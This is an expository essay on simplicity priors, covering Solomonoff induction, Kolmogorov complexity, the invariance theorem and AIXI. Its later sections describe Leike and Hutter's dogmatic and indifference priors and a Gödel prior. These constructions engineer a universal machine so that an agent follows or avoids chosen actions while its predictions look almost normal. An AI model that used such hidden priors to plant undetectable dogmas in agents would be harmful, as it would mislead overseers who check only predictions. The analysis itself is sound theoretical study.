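# Can simplicity priors be engineered to favour particular goals or world models?

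## Description languages, simplicity and prior probability

A simplicity prior gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions more probability before any data come in. It formalises Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the explanation that assumes least, by writing each hypothesis in a fixed code, called a description language, and giving it less probability the more bits it takes up. Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) gave the idea its general form by basing prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that a universal computer needs to produce a sequence. It already discussed how far the results depend on the computer used. Whoever chooses that computer has some influence over what a learning system treats as simple.

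### Why a learner needs a prior

Hypothesis A is that all emeralds are green. Hypothesis B is that emeralds found by day 9 are green and those found later are blue. If nine emeralds have been found by the evening of day 9, all of them green, both hypotheses fit every observation but predict different colours for any emerald found the next day. Further study of the nine stones will not show which hypothesis is true.

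B looks contrived, but it is hard to say why. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain time and blue otherwise. In a vocabulary with that word, B reads "all emeralds are grue", which is as short as A. "Grue" may seem to be a composite of "green" and "blue", but Goodman argued that which words look composite depends on which words the speaker starts with. His argument, which *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* sets out, uses a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before that time and green otherwise. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as "grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise".

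A learner that treats every possible sequence of observations as equally likely cannot learn to predict the next one. Suppose it records green as 1 and blue as 0, and gives all 1,024 possible sequences of ten records the same probability. After nine 1s, two sequences remain, one ending in 1 and the other in 0, and they are still equally likely. The same would be true of a longer sequence after nine million 1s. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* concludes that learning is impossible without some assumption about the world. It links this to David Hume's doubts about induction and to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which, roughly, no learning algorithm should be expected in advance to beat any other. Any learner that does predict therefore has an inductive bias, such as a simplicity prior, that makes it choose one hypothesis over another that fits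 the data equally well.

### Programs as descriptions

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two thousand-digit numbers, one random and one made up entirely of 9s. "One thousand 9s in a row" identifies the second number in about 25 characters. "A random thousand-digit number" is also short, but it fits a vast quantity of numbers, and specifying one of them requires writing out roughly a thousand digits. On this approach, complexity is the length of the shortest complete description.

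English is too loose for measuring the length of descriptions exactly, so the theory describes an object with a computer program that prints it. The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. A universal Turing machine can do the job of any other Turing machine. Given the number i of another machine and an input x, it reproduces what machine i would do with x. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Python, Lisp and even Minecraft have the same power. Choosing one of the infinitely many universal machines fixes a description language, because the machine determines what each string of bits describes.

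Once a universal machine U is in place, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x,

where p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. A switch to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x, a result known as the invariance theorem.

The programs must be prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. The four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. A reader who receives 0111010110 can cut it into 0, 111, 0, 10, 110 without any spaces or commas. Prefix-free codes also obey Kraft's inequality: if each codeword of length n receives the weight 2^−n, the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. For these four codewords, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

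Solomonoff's original scheme lacked the condition, and Bédard shows how it fails. Some machine ignores its input and always prints x. When U imitates that machine, any input works, so x has 2^n programs with inputs of length n. Each extra bit of input halves the weight of a program but doubles the number of programs, so every length contributes the same amount and the total is infinite.

### The universal prior

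With prefix-free programs the sum converges, and the universal prior can take its usual form:

P(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p for which U(p) = x.

P(x) is the probability that the machine prints x when a coin toss decides each bit it reads. Each additional bit halves a program's contribution to P(x), so the shortest programs contribute most. Bédard proves that P(x) is at least 2^−K(x) and at most a fixed multiple of it, a result called the coding theorem. Strings with short descriptions are therefore the ones that random code is most likely to produce, up to that fixed factor.

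To predict what follows x, a learner changes the sum slightly and counts every program whose output begins with x. If this sum is M(x), the probability that the next symbol is b is M(x followed by b) divided by M(x). *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives this formula for Solomonoff induction.

The same predictor can also be written as a mixture of hypotheses, which is often easier to reason with. The mixture includes every hypothesis that a computer could use to assign probabilities to sequences, including probabilistic hypotheses. Each hypothesis h has weight w(h) = 2^−K(h), and the probability of x is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to it. Rathmanner and Hutter explain why this mixture agrees, up to a constant factor, with the sum over programs, even though every program is deterministic. Any probabilistic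 hypothesis is a blend of deterministic ones. For example, someone who knows that a cat is behind one door and a dog behind the other, and is 60 per cent sure which is which, has two definite worlds in mind but still gives a probabilistic forecast.

*A Technical Introduction* derives the mixture more directly. The opening bits of a random program specify a set of probabilistic laws, and the remaining bits determine the chance events under those laws. The two forms agree exactly if the weight of a hypothesis is the probability that random bits begin with some encoding of it. However, changing the universal machine can shift these weights without limit, whereas it shifts the weights 2^−K(h) by at most a constant factor.

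Learning on the mixture is ordinary Bayesian updating. When data arrive, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then divides each result by the total so the weights sum to 1 again. To predict, it averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, using the new weights.

No computer can carry this out exactly, and K(x) itself is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute K(x). Then another program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above some number B. That program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about 2 log B bits to store B. For a large enough B, it is much shorter than B bits, which contradicts the complexity of the string it prints. A computer can approximate the universal prior from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−|p| whenever a program p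 prints x. The total climbs towards P(x), but there is no general way to tell how far off it is. The universal prior is therefore a theoretical ideal, and practical systems have to use something else.

### One pair of hypotheses in two languages

A made-up language called Basic shows how much can depend on vocabulary. Every Basic program opens with a two-bit word. The word 00 means "always" and is followed by a three-bit name for one of eight colours. The word 01 means "switch" and is followed by the three-bit names of two different colours, then a four-bit name for the day on which the second colour takes over. The words 10 and 11 are not used yet. Because the opening word determines the program's length, no program is the beginning of another.

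Hypothesis A is "always green", which takes 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Hypothesis B is "switch from green to blue on day 10", which takes 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 12 bits. Their prior weights are 1/32 and 1/4,096, so the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of A.

A language called Extended adds a single primitive and changes nothing else. The spare word 10 becomes a complete program that means "green through day 9, blue from day 10". A still takes 5 bits, but B now takes 2 and has a weight of 1/4. The old 12-bit program for B still works, but it adds a negligible 1/4,096. The odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of B.

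| | Basic | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Length of A | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Length of B | 12 bits | 2 bits |
| Prior odds, A to B | 128 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Probability of a green stone on day 10 | 99.2% | 11.1% |

The last row assumes that A and B are the only hypotheses. It also gives the forecast on the evening of day 9, because both hypotheses assigned probability 1 to each of the nine green stones, so observing them did not change the odds. Two learners with the same observations and the same rule for turning length into probability therefore make opposite forecasts.

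A green stone on day 10 would refute B in either language. Updating is more gradual if the observer mistakes green for blue, or blue for green, one time in ten. Each green reading from day 10 onwards then has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so it multiplies the odds for A by 9. For a learner that uses Extended, those odds start at 1 to 8 and rise to 9 to 8 after one such reading and 81 to 8, or about ten to one, after two. For a learner that uses Basic, they start at 128 to 1 and exceed 10,000 to 1 after two readings. Evidence can overturn the prior advantage that a language gives a hypothesis, but only if the hypotheses make different predictions about something the learner observes.

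### World models and goals

The example so far concerns only prediction. A hypothesis such as A is a small world model that predicts observations. A fuller model would also predict what follows from each action an agent might take. A goal is what an agent's behaviour aims at, and it is usually represented as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

Two dealers have the option to buy the day-10 stone unseen. One has customers only for green stones, the other only for blue. If both reason in Basic, they expect green, so only the green dealer buys. If both switch to Extended, they expect blue, so only the blue dealer buys. Changing the language changes what the dealers believe and do, but not what they want.

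Rathmanner and Hutter describe intelligence as optimal inference combined with optimal decision making. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI follows this description by combining the universal prior, which handles inference, with the pursuit of reward. Because that prior covers predictions rather than aims, an argument about simplicity that holds for world models needs separate support before it applies to goals. Reward functions can also be written as programs and measured in bits, so a simplicity prior over goals is possible in principle. But while a stone observed on day 10 can be evidence against a world model, no observation of a stone can show that a dealer was wrong to want green ones.

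### What a designer can change

The most direct thing to change is the description language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that a finite body of background knowledge can be written into the description of a new universal computer. Ordinary Solomonoff induction on the new computer then gives the same results as induction on the old one with the knowledge supplied separately. Extended is a small example of this, with one false piece of background knowledge built in. The freedom to choose the machine could help someone steer a learner, but theorists have mostly regarded it as a nuisance. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that the existing literature describes Solomonoff induction as highly dependent on the choice of universal machine, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that many see this as a main challenge to the theory.

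A designer can also keep the language and reweight its programs, for example by adding a penalty. In Basic, a penalty of 10 bits on every program that opens with "always" makes A count as 15 bits against 12 for B. The odds become 8 to 1 for B, just as in Extended. This match is an example of a general pattern, since *Solomonoff induction* treats choosing a universal machine as equivalent to choosing a computable weighting for the mixture. A penalty may still be easier to write down, because it can apply to a property that many hypotheses share, such as a long running time, without the designer having to list the hypotheses in advance.

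The designer of a neural network controls its architecture (how its units connect), the starting values of its parameters, the training data, and the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce error. Nobody explicitly writes down the code that determines the lengths of the network's hypotheses. Instead, the architecture, starting values and procedure together imply an effective prior, a distribution over the functions the network might come to compute. *A Technical Introduction* compares this with the universal prior, with random parameters in an architecture playing the role of random bits in a universal machine. It adds that the parallel would be close if gradient descent, the usual adjustment procedure, turned out to resemble Bayesian updating, but leaves open whether it does.

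How far can a designer make a learning system favour a chosen model of the world through the description language, the weighting, or the architecture and training? Can any of these also make it favour a chosen goal?

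## The view that enough data makes the choice of language unimportant

In the emerald example, a learner that used Extended began at odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and two green readings reversed them. Many theorists of universal induction expect data to correct for a bad language in general. They argue that such a language delays learning by only a fixed amount, however long the learner observes. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, makes this case at length and calls Solomonoff's choice of prior "essentially unique".

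### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V, and suppose that some fixed string c makes U behave like V. For every program p, U(cp) = V(p), where cp is c followed by p. The string c is a compiler: it lets U run anything written for V. If p is the shortest program that prints x on V, then cp prints x on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ |c| + |p| = K_V(x) + |c|.

A compiler d in the other direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |d|. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the larger of |c| and |d|, and neither compiler depends on x. This proves the invariance theorem, and the length of the compiler is called the compiler constant. Basic and Extended are far too small to be universal, but the difference between them is also bounded, since no hypothesis is more than ten bits longer in one than in the other.

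The proof requires a compiler that leaves the rest of the program unchanged, and some machines that can run any computation do not allow one. For example, a machine W could read its input in pairs, treat 00 as 0 and 11 as 1, stall on any other pair, and run V on the result. W can compute whatever V can, but its programs are twice as long, so K_W(x) = 2K_V(x). The gap therefore grows without limit as x becomes more complex. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* excludes such machines by calling a computer universal only if it can imitate each other machine using a fixed prefix for that machine.

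### From code length to prediction loss

The theorem has a counterpart for M(x), the probability that a random program's output begins with x. With probability 2^−|c|, the coin tosses that supply U's program begin with c, and U then does with the remaining tosses exactly what V would do. For every x, therefore,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^−|c| × M_V(x).

This property is called dominance. U may reach x by other routes as well, but those can only add to the left-hand side.

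To see what dominance means for forecasts, charge a predictor −log2 of the probability it gave to whatever happened. A forecast of 1/2 costs one bit, a forecast of 1 per cent for the actual outcome costs about 6.6 bits, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give M(x), so these losses add up to −log2 M(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

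total loss of U on x ≤ total loss of V on x + |c|.

This holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. If the compiler is 1,000 bits long and V predicts almost perfectly, U can assign the actual outcome a probability of only 1 per cent at most about 150 times, however long the sequence is. Over a million forecasts, choosing the poorer machine adds at most a thousandth of a bit per forecast to the loss, on average.

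The argument also works for a single hypothesis h inside a mixture. The mixture gives x at least w(h) times the probability that h gives it, so its total loss exceeds that of h by at most −log2 w(h), which is K(h) bits under the universal prior. Hutter uses this to show how quickly the forecasts approach the truth when a computable law µ generates the data. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the square roots of the forecast and true probabilities. The expected total of these errors over all future time is at most K(µ) × ln 2. Because this bound is finite, the errors shrink to zero and the forecasts converge on the true probabilities with probability 1.

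Similar bounds apply to decisions. If the loss from each decision is between 0 and 1, the square root of the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of a decision-maker who knew µ by at most the square root of 2K(µ) × ln 2. For a law of 100 bits, this limit is about 11.8. If the decision-maker who knew µ had an expected total loss of 1,000,000, the learner's would be at most about 1,023,700.

Hutter also compares the universal prior with priors statisticians commonly use. One of these treats every possible fraction of black ravens as equally likely. It gives zero probability to the fraction being exactly 1, so the hypothesis that all ravens are black keeps probability zero however many black ravens an observer sees. The universal prior gives that hypothesis some weight whichever machine defines the prior, so evidence can raise the hypothesis's probability. The common prior also depends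 on how the observer sorts the birds. It gives the first raven a 1/2 chance of being black if the categories are "black" and "not black", but a 1/3 chance if they are "black", "white" and "coloured". Any simple regrouping of this kind changes the universal prior's weights by at most a constant factor.

However, the dominance argument does not depend on simplicity, because the bound −log2 w(h) holds for any positive weights that sum to at most 1, whether or not they favour short programs. *Solomonoff induction* argues that the universal prior is provably reliable because of its dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. If enough data makes the choice of language unimportant, it also makes a preference for simplicity unimportant, among hypotheses that the data can distinguish.

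### How long a head start lasts

Suppose a description language makes hypothesis B 20 bits shorter than hypothesis A. The prior odds are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of B. Suppose also that each outcome the learner observes had probability 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B. Each observation multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, a gain of log2 1.5 = 0.585 bits. A becomes more probable than B at the 35th observation, when its total gain rises from 19.9 bits to 20.5. After another 35 observations, the odds favour A by about two million to one.

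This assumes that the likelier outcome occurs every time. If A is true, the less likely outcome should occur one time in ten. B gives that outcome a probability of 0.4, so each occurrence shifts the evidence two bits toward B. The average gain for A falls to 0.326 bits per observation, and A needs about 61 observations.

| B's head start | A's gain per observation | Observations before A leads |
|---|---|---|
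| 20 bits | 0.585 bits (0.9 against 0.6 every time) | 35 |
| 20 bits | 0.326 bits on average (A true) | about 61 |
| 20 bits | 0.024 bits (0.61 against 0.60 every time) | 839 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.585 bits | 1,710 |
| 2^30 bits | 0.585 bits | about 1.8 billion |
| 20 bits | 0 (A and B agree) | never |

The waiting time is the head start divided by the gain. The theorem guarantees that a compiler constant exists for any two machines, but the constant can be any size, so the theorem does not limit the head start. Hutter expects "natural" machines to have compilers of reasonable length, for example 100 or perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. A head start of 2^30 bits would be decisive for a learner with a million observations, though harmless for one with unlimited observations.

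In the last row, by contrast, A and B give every observed outcome the same probability, so each observation multiplies the odds by 1. B stays 20 bits ahead whether there are 35 observations or 35 million. This does not contradict the loss bound, which limits errors in prediction, because a learner that favours B has so far predicted exactly as well as one that favours A.

Two hypotheses that agree in this way can still differ in what matters. They may describe the same past but make different predictions about later events, and for a learner that only watches, this difference may eventually show up in the data. They may also agree about everything that follows from the actions the learner has taken, but differ about an action it has never tried. That difference may never show up if the preferred hypothesis predicts that the untried action would be disastrous, because the learner then has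 a reason to keep avoiding it.

### Short data and late surprises

Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary when the data are shorter than a typical compiler. His remedy is to use background knowledge, since a learner rarely has only the short sequence x. The learner can put everything already known, y, before x and predict the continuation of the long string yx. Its predictions should then depend less on the choice among "reasonable" machines. Alternatively, it can keep y on a separate input tape and measure the complexity of each hypothesis given y.

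A related bound shows how much this can help. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one picture whose shortest description takes about a million bits. The bound on total errors allows nearly a million, too many for a useful guarantee. After the learner has seen the picture once, however, "the same again" is a short description of the law behind the sequence. The bound on future errors depends on how many bits it takes to describe the law given the data so far, plus a small term for the number of observations, and it falls to a constant. Background knowledge helps in the same way when it contains evidence about the question, but it cannot separate A from B if they agree on y as well as on x. The remedy also assumes that the machine is reasonable, which is a claim about languages and needs its own argument.

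Even when the total loss is small, the bound does not determine when it occurs. After n black ravens, the universal predictor assigns a probability of 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, to the next raven being another colour. This probability usually shrinks as n grows, but it rises when n has a short description. For example, it is higher at n = 2^20 than at a typical number of similar size. Hutter concedes that this looks odd, and notes that the bound on total loss keeps such spikes from being too large too often.

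The loss from giving a false hypothesis a head start can come all at once. Suppose that A and B make the same forecasts for 10,000 days and then make opposite forecasts with certainty, and that A is true. If B starts with a 20-bit lead, the learner gives the actual outcome on day 10,001 a probability of about one in a million. It loses 20 bits, rules B out and makes no further mistakes because of B. The bound on total prediction loss counts this as 20 bits whether the forecast concerned the colour of a stone or the safety of a bridge, so it gives little protection where one serious mistake would end the learning.

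### Similar complexities, different forecasts

*Solomonoff induction* argues that invariance is "a long way" from two machines making the same predictions. Part of its argument concerns the order in which someone chooses the machines and the sequence. If they fix two machines first and then let the sequence grow, the difference in complexity stays below a constant, so the difference per symbol goes to zero. But if they fix the sequence first, they can then choose machines that make the difference as large as they like. A person predicting tomorrow from what has happened so far is in the second position, as is a designer who picks a machine with a particular hypothesis in mind.

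The same holds for probabilities. For two fixed machines and a sequence of t symbols, the t-th roots of the probabilities they give the sequence converge. This is a weak form of agreement, because if one machine gives a million-symbol sequence 2^1,000 times the probability that the other does, the millionth roots differ by a factor of only about 1.0007. For any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are also sequences on which their forecasts for the next symbol never converge. Any computable law gives such sequences probability zero, so a defender of the view can reasonably set them aside if the world follows a computable law. The ratio between the two probabilities at a fixed, finite length is harder to dismiss, because every learner makes its forecasts after finitely many observations.

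### Neth's dilemma

The convergence results describe a predictor that no computer can run, so a working learner needs a computable substitute. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that every such substitute predicts some computable sequence badly. To construct such a sequence, D, one runs the learner and, after each forecast, adds a symbol to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less. D is computable because the learner is. The learner loses at least one bit on every symbol of D, so its total loss grows without limit, while a predictor that contains the program for D can predict the whole sequence with no loss.

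*Solomonoff induction* credits the philosopher Sven Neth with the following dilemma. Critics object that Solomonoff's predictions depend on the machine, and defenders reply that the predictions converge in the long run. Critics also object that nobody can compute the predictions, and defenders reply that a computer can approximate them. These replies conflict, because two computable approximations need not converge. Suppose that a second computable learner includes the program for D among its hypotheses. On D, its forecasts approach certainty, while the first learner never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2. If the two learners differ because their designers started from different languages, no amount of data removes this effect of language. The exact predictions would still converge, but nobody can compute them.

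One reply is that the learner's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and the approximation is only a tool for estimating them. But it is hard to say what would make it true that a physical system holds an uncomputable prior when everything it does follows from computable steps. Another reply is to allow only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These do converge, but each gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Since they agree, they all exclude the same sequences in advance, although the prior was supposed to leave every computable pattern open. A subjective Bayesian, who regards a prior as one person's starting assumptions, can accept the dilemma. On that view, people converge when they share enough assumptions, and no prior should be expected to be universal.

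*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* concedes that every computable predictor can do infinitely worse than some rival that takes about as long to run. Adding the rival to the mixture does not solve the problem, because the enlarged mixture has a rival of its own and takes longer to compute. The paper therefore treats Solomonoff induction as an ideal for unlimited computation and sets aside the trade-off between computing time and data. That is a legitimate use of an ideal, but it gives an engineer little guidance. *Solomonoff induction* adds that any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal under some choice of universal machine and finite limits.

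The bound −log2 w(h) holds for any countable mixture, including a computable one that covers only some of the computable hypotheses. If two learners use such mixtures and both give some weight to the true hypothesis, their forecasts still converge with probability 1. The dilemma rules out a guarantee that covers every computable pattern at once. For a learner that someone can actually build, long-run agreement depends on which hypotheses the designer included, as well as on how much data arrives.

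### Putting the better language into the data

*Understanding Generalization* also gives a newer defence of the view. It acknowledges that the constants in the usual theorems become large when the competitor is a specialised method that exploits background information, so it proposes giving the learner that information too. The learner keeps a fixed reference computer but gains access to a store q of everything available to it, such as files, software and a snapshot of the web. The paper calls the computer and q together an information vantage point. The store may already contain an interpreter for a language that suits the problem better than the reference language. A short program can then fetch the interpreter by its address instead of including a whole compiler.

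Let M^q be the universal predictor with access to q, and let p be the code of any competing predictor. The main theorem states that

loss of M^q on x − loss of p on x ≤ I(p : x given q) + a constant,

where I(p : x given q) is the number of bits that access to p saves in predicting x when q is already available. The proof uses dominance again. Up to a constant, a universal predictor with access to p loses no more than p itself, and the saving in bits measures what that access is worth.

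This improves on a bound that grows with the whole length of p. If a competitor's code consists of a short randomised algorithm followed by infinitely many random bits, its complexity is infinite, but the new bound stays small because the random bits carry no information about x. A competitor can beat the learner by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data that q lacks. A second theorem shows that no short program can reliably produce such information from nothing. The paper concludes that nobody needs to worry about having picked the "wrong" universal computer.

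The theorem supports this conclusion for total prediction loss on the data x. It doesn't help to choose between two hypotheses that agree on x, and its constant still depends on the reference computer, which the paper says can be chosen to keep the constants small. Access to a language also differs from a preference for it. The Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary collection of every possible 410-page book, contains every useful book, but the directions to any one of them would be as long as the text itself. The paper allows for an exception, since a library could display *Hamlet* on an altar and leave the other books on unremarkable shelves. That arrangement acts as a description language, because a hypothesis with a short address takes few bits to specify. The paper also accepts that an AI system does not choose its own vantage point, and that the engineer who builds the system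 effectively chooses it.

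## The view that a language can be built to favour any hypothesis or policy

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, describes a universal machine, U_bad, built to favour a single string, s. The string is the record of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine, U_nice. U_bad first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, U_bad prints s and stops. If the bit is 1, U_bad runs U_nice on the rest of the input. U_nice gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, while U_bad gives it more than one half.

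U_bad is still universal, because one extra bit of input makes it behave like U_nice. The invariance theorem also holds, but the compiler constant is about a million bits, because U_nice needs all of s as data to imitate U_bad. Müller finds U_bad unnatural, but notes that algorithmic information theory offers no obvious way to judge one universal machine better than another.

For a learner that only predicts, this bias does little harm. On U_bad, the probability that the output begins with x is

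M_bad(x) = ½ × (1 if s begins with x, otherwise 0) + ½ × M_nice(x).

Once a symbol differs from s, the first term becomes zero, and the forecasts match those of U_nice exactly from then on. If the data are unrelated to s, the bias adds one bit of loss in total. A learner that also acts can do much worse, because its beliefs affect what it observes.

### AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, adds planning to the universal prior. At each step it chooses an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is an environment ν, a program that gives the probability of every percept after a given history and action. AIXI weights and updates these hypotheses as a universal predictor does, and ξ is the resulting mixture.

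A policy assigns an action to each history. Its value in an environment is the average reward it is expected to earn from now on, usually with less weight on later rewards. Values range from 0, for no reward, to 1, for the maximum reward at every future step. AIXI takes the action with the highest value in the mixture ξ, assuming it will also choose the best actions afterwards.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI's hypotheses cover reward functions as well as how the environment works, so AIXI has to learn what earns reward. It explores only when it expects what it learns to bring more reward later. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls the AIXI model "completely and essentially uniquely defined", but its definition includes a universal machine that someone has to choose.

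### The mixing lemma

There is an invariance theorem for prediction, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that there can be none for AIXI. Their basic tool is the mixing lemma. Take a universal mixture ξ, which gives every environment on AIXI's list some positive weight, and any single environment ρ from the list. Choose a fraction q above zero and a fraction q′ such that q + q′ is at most 1. Then

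ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture. To prove this, multiply every old weight by q and add q′ to the weight of ρ. Every environment still has positive weight, which is all that universality requires.

Müller's machine does the same for a string, with q and q′ both equal to one half. Using the lemma, a designer can give 99.9 per cent of the prior to any one environment on the list while keeping every other environment in the mixture at a thousandth of its former weight.

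### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's first bad prior makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. Suppose AIXI maximises reward over only the next m steps and chooses between action 0 and action 1 at each step. A machine U′ assigns one of the first m bits of its program to each step and runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine. When a step's bit is 1, the rest of the program receives the opposite of the action AIXI took.

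All rows of switches have the same length, so they have equal weight. For any action AIXI considers, half the weight is on programs that will receive a 0 and half on programs that will receive a 1. Past percepts may show how earlier switches were set, but they give no information about the next one. Every policy therefore has the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

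For a lifetime of a million steps, this machine has no program shorter than a million bits, and the construction fails if AIXI's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. The machine also favours no particular behaviour.

### The dogmatic prior

The second bad prior can impose almost any behaviour. Suppose that AIXI faces two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.2 per pull and the right one gives 0.9, but AIXI does not know this. The designer wants it to follow the policy π, "always pull the left lever". The construction works for any computable policy and any threshold ε above zero.

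The designer first defines a punishing environment ρ. As long as every action agrees with π, ρ gives each percept the same probability as the ordinary mixture ξ. From the first action that departs from π onward, the reward is 0 at every step, whatever the agent does. Since π has a program and a computer can approximate ξ from below, ρ is on AIXI's list of environments.

The designer then mixes the two:

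ξ′ = (1 − ε)ρ + εξ.

ξ′ is universal by the mixing lemma. These weights come from Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The 2015 proof uses 1/2 and ε/2, which give almost the same posterior.

Suppose that AIXI has obeyed π so far, and call its history h. Because ρ and ξ agree about everything that happens under π, ρ(h) = ξ(h), and ξ′(h) has the same value. The posterior weight of the punishing environment is therefore

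(1 − ε) × ρ(h)/ξ′(h) = 1 − ε,

exactly what it was before AIXI saw anything.

Now compare the two choices. If AIXI continues to obey, ρ and ξ still agree, so the value of obeying is V, the value that the ordinary mixture gives to π. If AIXI departs from π, it receives nothing under ρ and at most 1 under ξ, so

value of departing ≤ (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε.

Whenever V is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

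With ε = 0.001, the punishing environment has a posterior weight of 0.999. Once AIXI has learned the left lever's rewards, and even after a million pulls, obeying is worth about 0.2, while pulling the right lever is worth at most 0.001.

Pulling the left lever again doesn't help AIXI tell which environment it is in, because the two differ only in what follows disobedience. One pull of the right lever would tell it, since a reward of 0.9 has zero probability in the punishing environment. AIXI never pulls the right lever because it expects to lose all future reward if it does. It can leave π only if the value of obeying falls to ε or below, when it has almost no expected reward left to lose.

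Leike and Hutter conclude that, for any computable policy and any margin the designer chooses, some universal prior makes AIXI earn within that margin of what the policy would earn in every environment. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, the policy need not be computable, because a finite list can hold all its actions. Other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if their hypotheses include environments of this kind and a designer can reweight them freely.

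### How far the biased machines are from an ordinary one

Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compiler lengths for both of their priors, and Leike adds a third prior, named after Kurt Gödel. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program that runs on the ordinary machine U and describes U itself.

| Biased machine | Bits for the ordinary machine to run it | Bits for it to run the ordinary machine |
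|---|---|---|
| Müller's U_bad | about 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log2 ε, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

For ε = 0.001, the last column gives 10 bits for the dogmatic prior. By the dominance argument, a predictor using this prior's machine can do at most about 10 bits worse than one using the ordinary machine. It therefore predicts nearly as well, yet the same machine fixes every action that AIXI takes. Lowering ε to one in a million adds only 10 more bits.

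An ordinary machine needs a compiler to imitate one devoted to a policy π, and the compiler's length includes K(π), the complexity of the policy. This makes the compiler long for an intricate policy, but "always pull the left lever" and "do nothing" take few bits. Requiring short compilers in both directions would therefore rule out machines devoted to intricate policies, but not those devoted to simple ones.

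The Gödel prior works against AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl runs a program only if it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that the program never overstates the value of its own policy. Leike alters the universal machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the search succeeded, the machine would report a value of 2, on a scale that ends at 1. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the altered machine does exactly what the original does. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that any program on the altered machine meets the condition, and AIXItl has nothing to run. Each hypothesis has the same length on both machines, so the failure comes entirely from how the machine is written.

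### A change of belief that looks like a change of goal

Like the stone dealers' switch to Extended, the dogmatic prior changes beliefs but not aims. AIXI still tries to maximise its reward, and the levers give the same rewards as before. But an agent that pulls the left lever a million times when a better one is available looks to an observer as if its goal is to pull the left lever.

Pushing the agent's hand onto the right lever once would show the difference. The resulting reward of 0.9 would rule out the punishing environment and leave AIXI with the ordinary mixture, so it would have good reason to pull the right lever again. An agent whose reward function assigned value to left pulls themselves would go back to the left lever.

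The distinction is less clear in AIXI, because its hypotheses include reward functions. One could also describe the dogmatic prior as a false belief about what earns reward. Evidence about reward can still correct such a belief, but not a goal.

The construction is of limited use to designers because it requires a program for π, and anyone who has that program can run it without AIXI. The same proof also works if the designer only wants to forbid certain actions. Let ρ give zero reward after any forbidden action and otherwise agree with ξ. AIXI then chooses freely among the permitted actions and avoids the forbidden ones as long as the best permitted policy has a value above ε. The designer needs only a program that recognises a forbidden action from the history of actions and percepts. Such a program is easy to write if the forbidden action is pulling a lever, but much harder if the action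 is harmful only because of its effects.

Leike and Hutter present their results as a warning about "unlucky or adversarial" choices of machine. A machine can contain a dogma that nobody intended, and an engineer who checked only the machine's predictions would see almost nothing wrong.

### Intelligence scores

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by summing, over all environments, the environment's weight times the policy's value there. If the same machine supplies both these weights and AIXI's prior, the sum equals the policy's value in the mixture ξ. AIXI then has the highest possible score by definition, so the measure cannot show that a dogmatic AIXI is defective.

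Leike and Hutter show that if the score uses an ordinary machine and AIXI's prior uses a different one, a suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. This is possible because some computable policy scores that badly and the prior can make AIXI imitate it.

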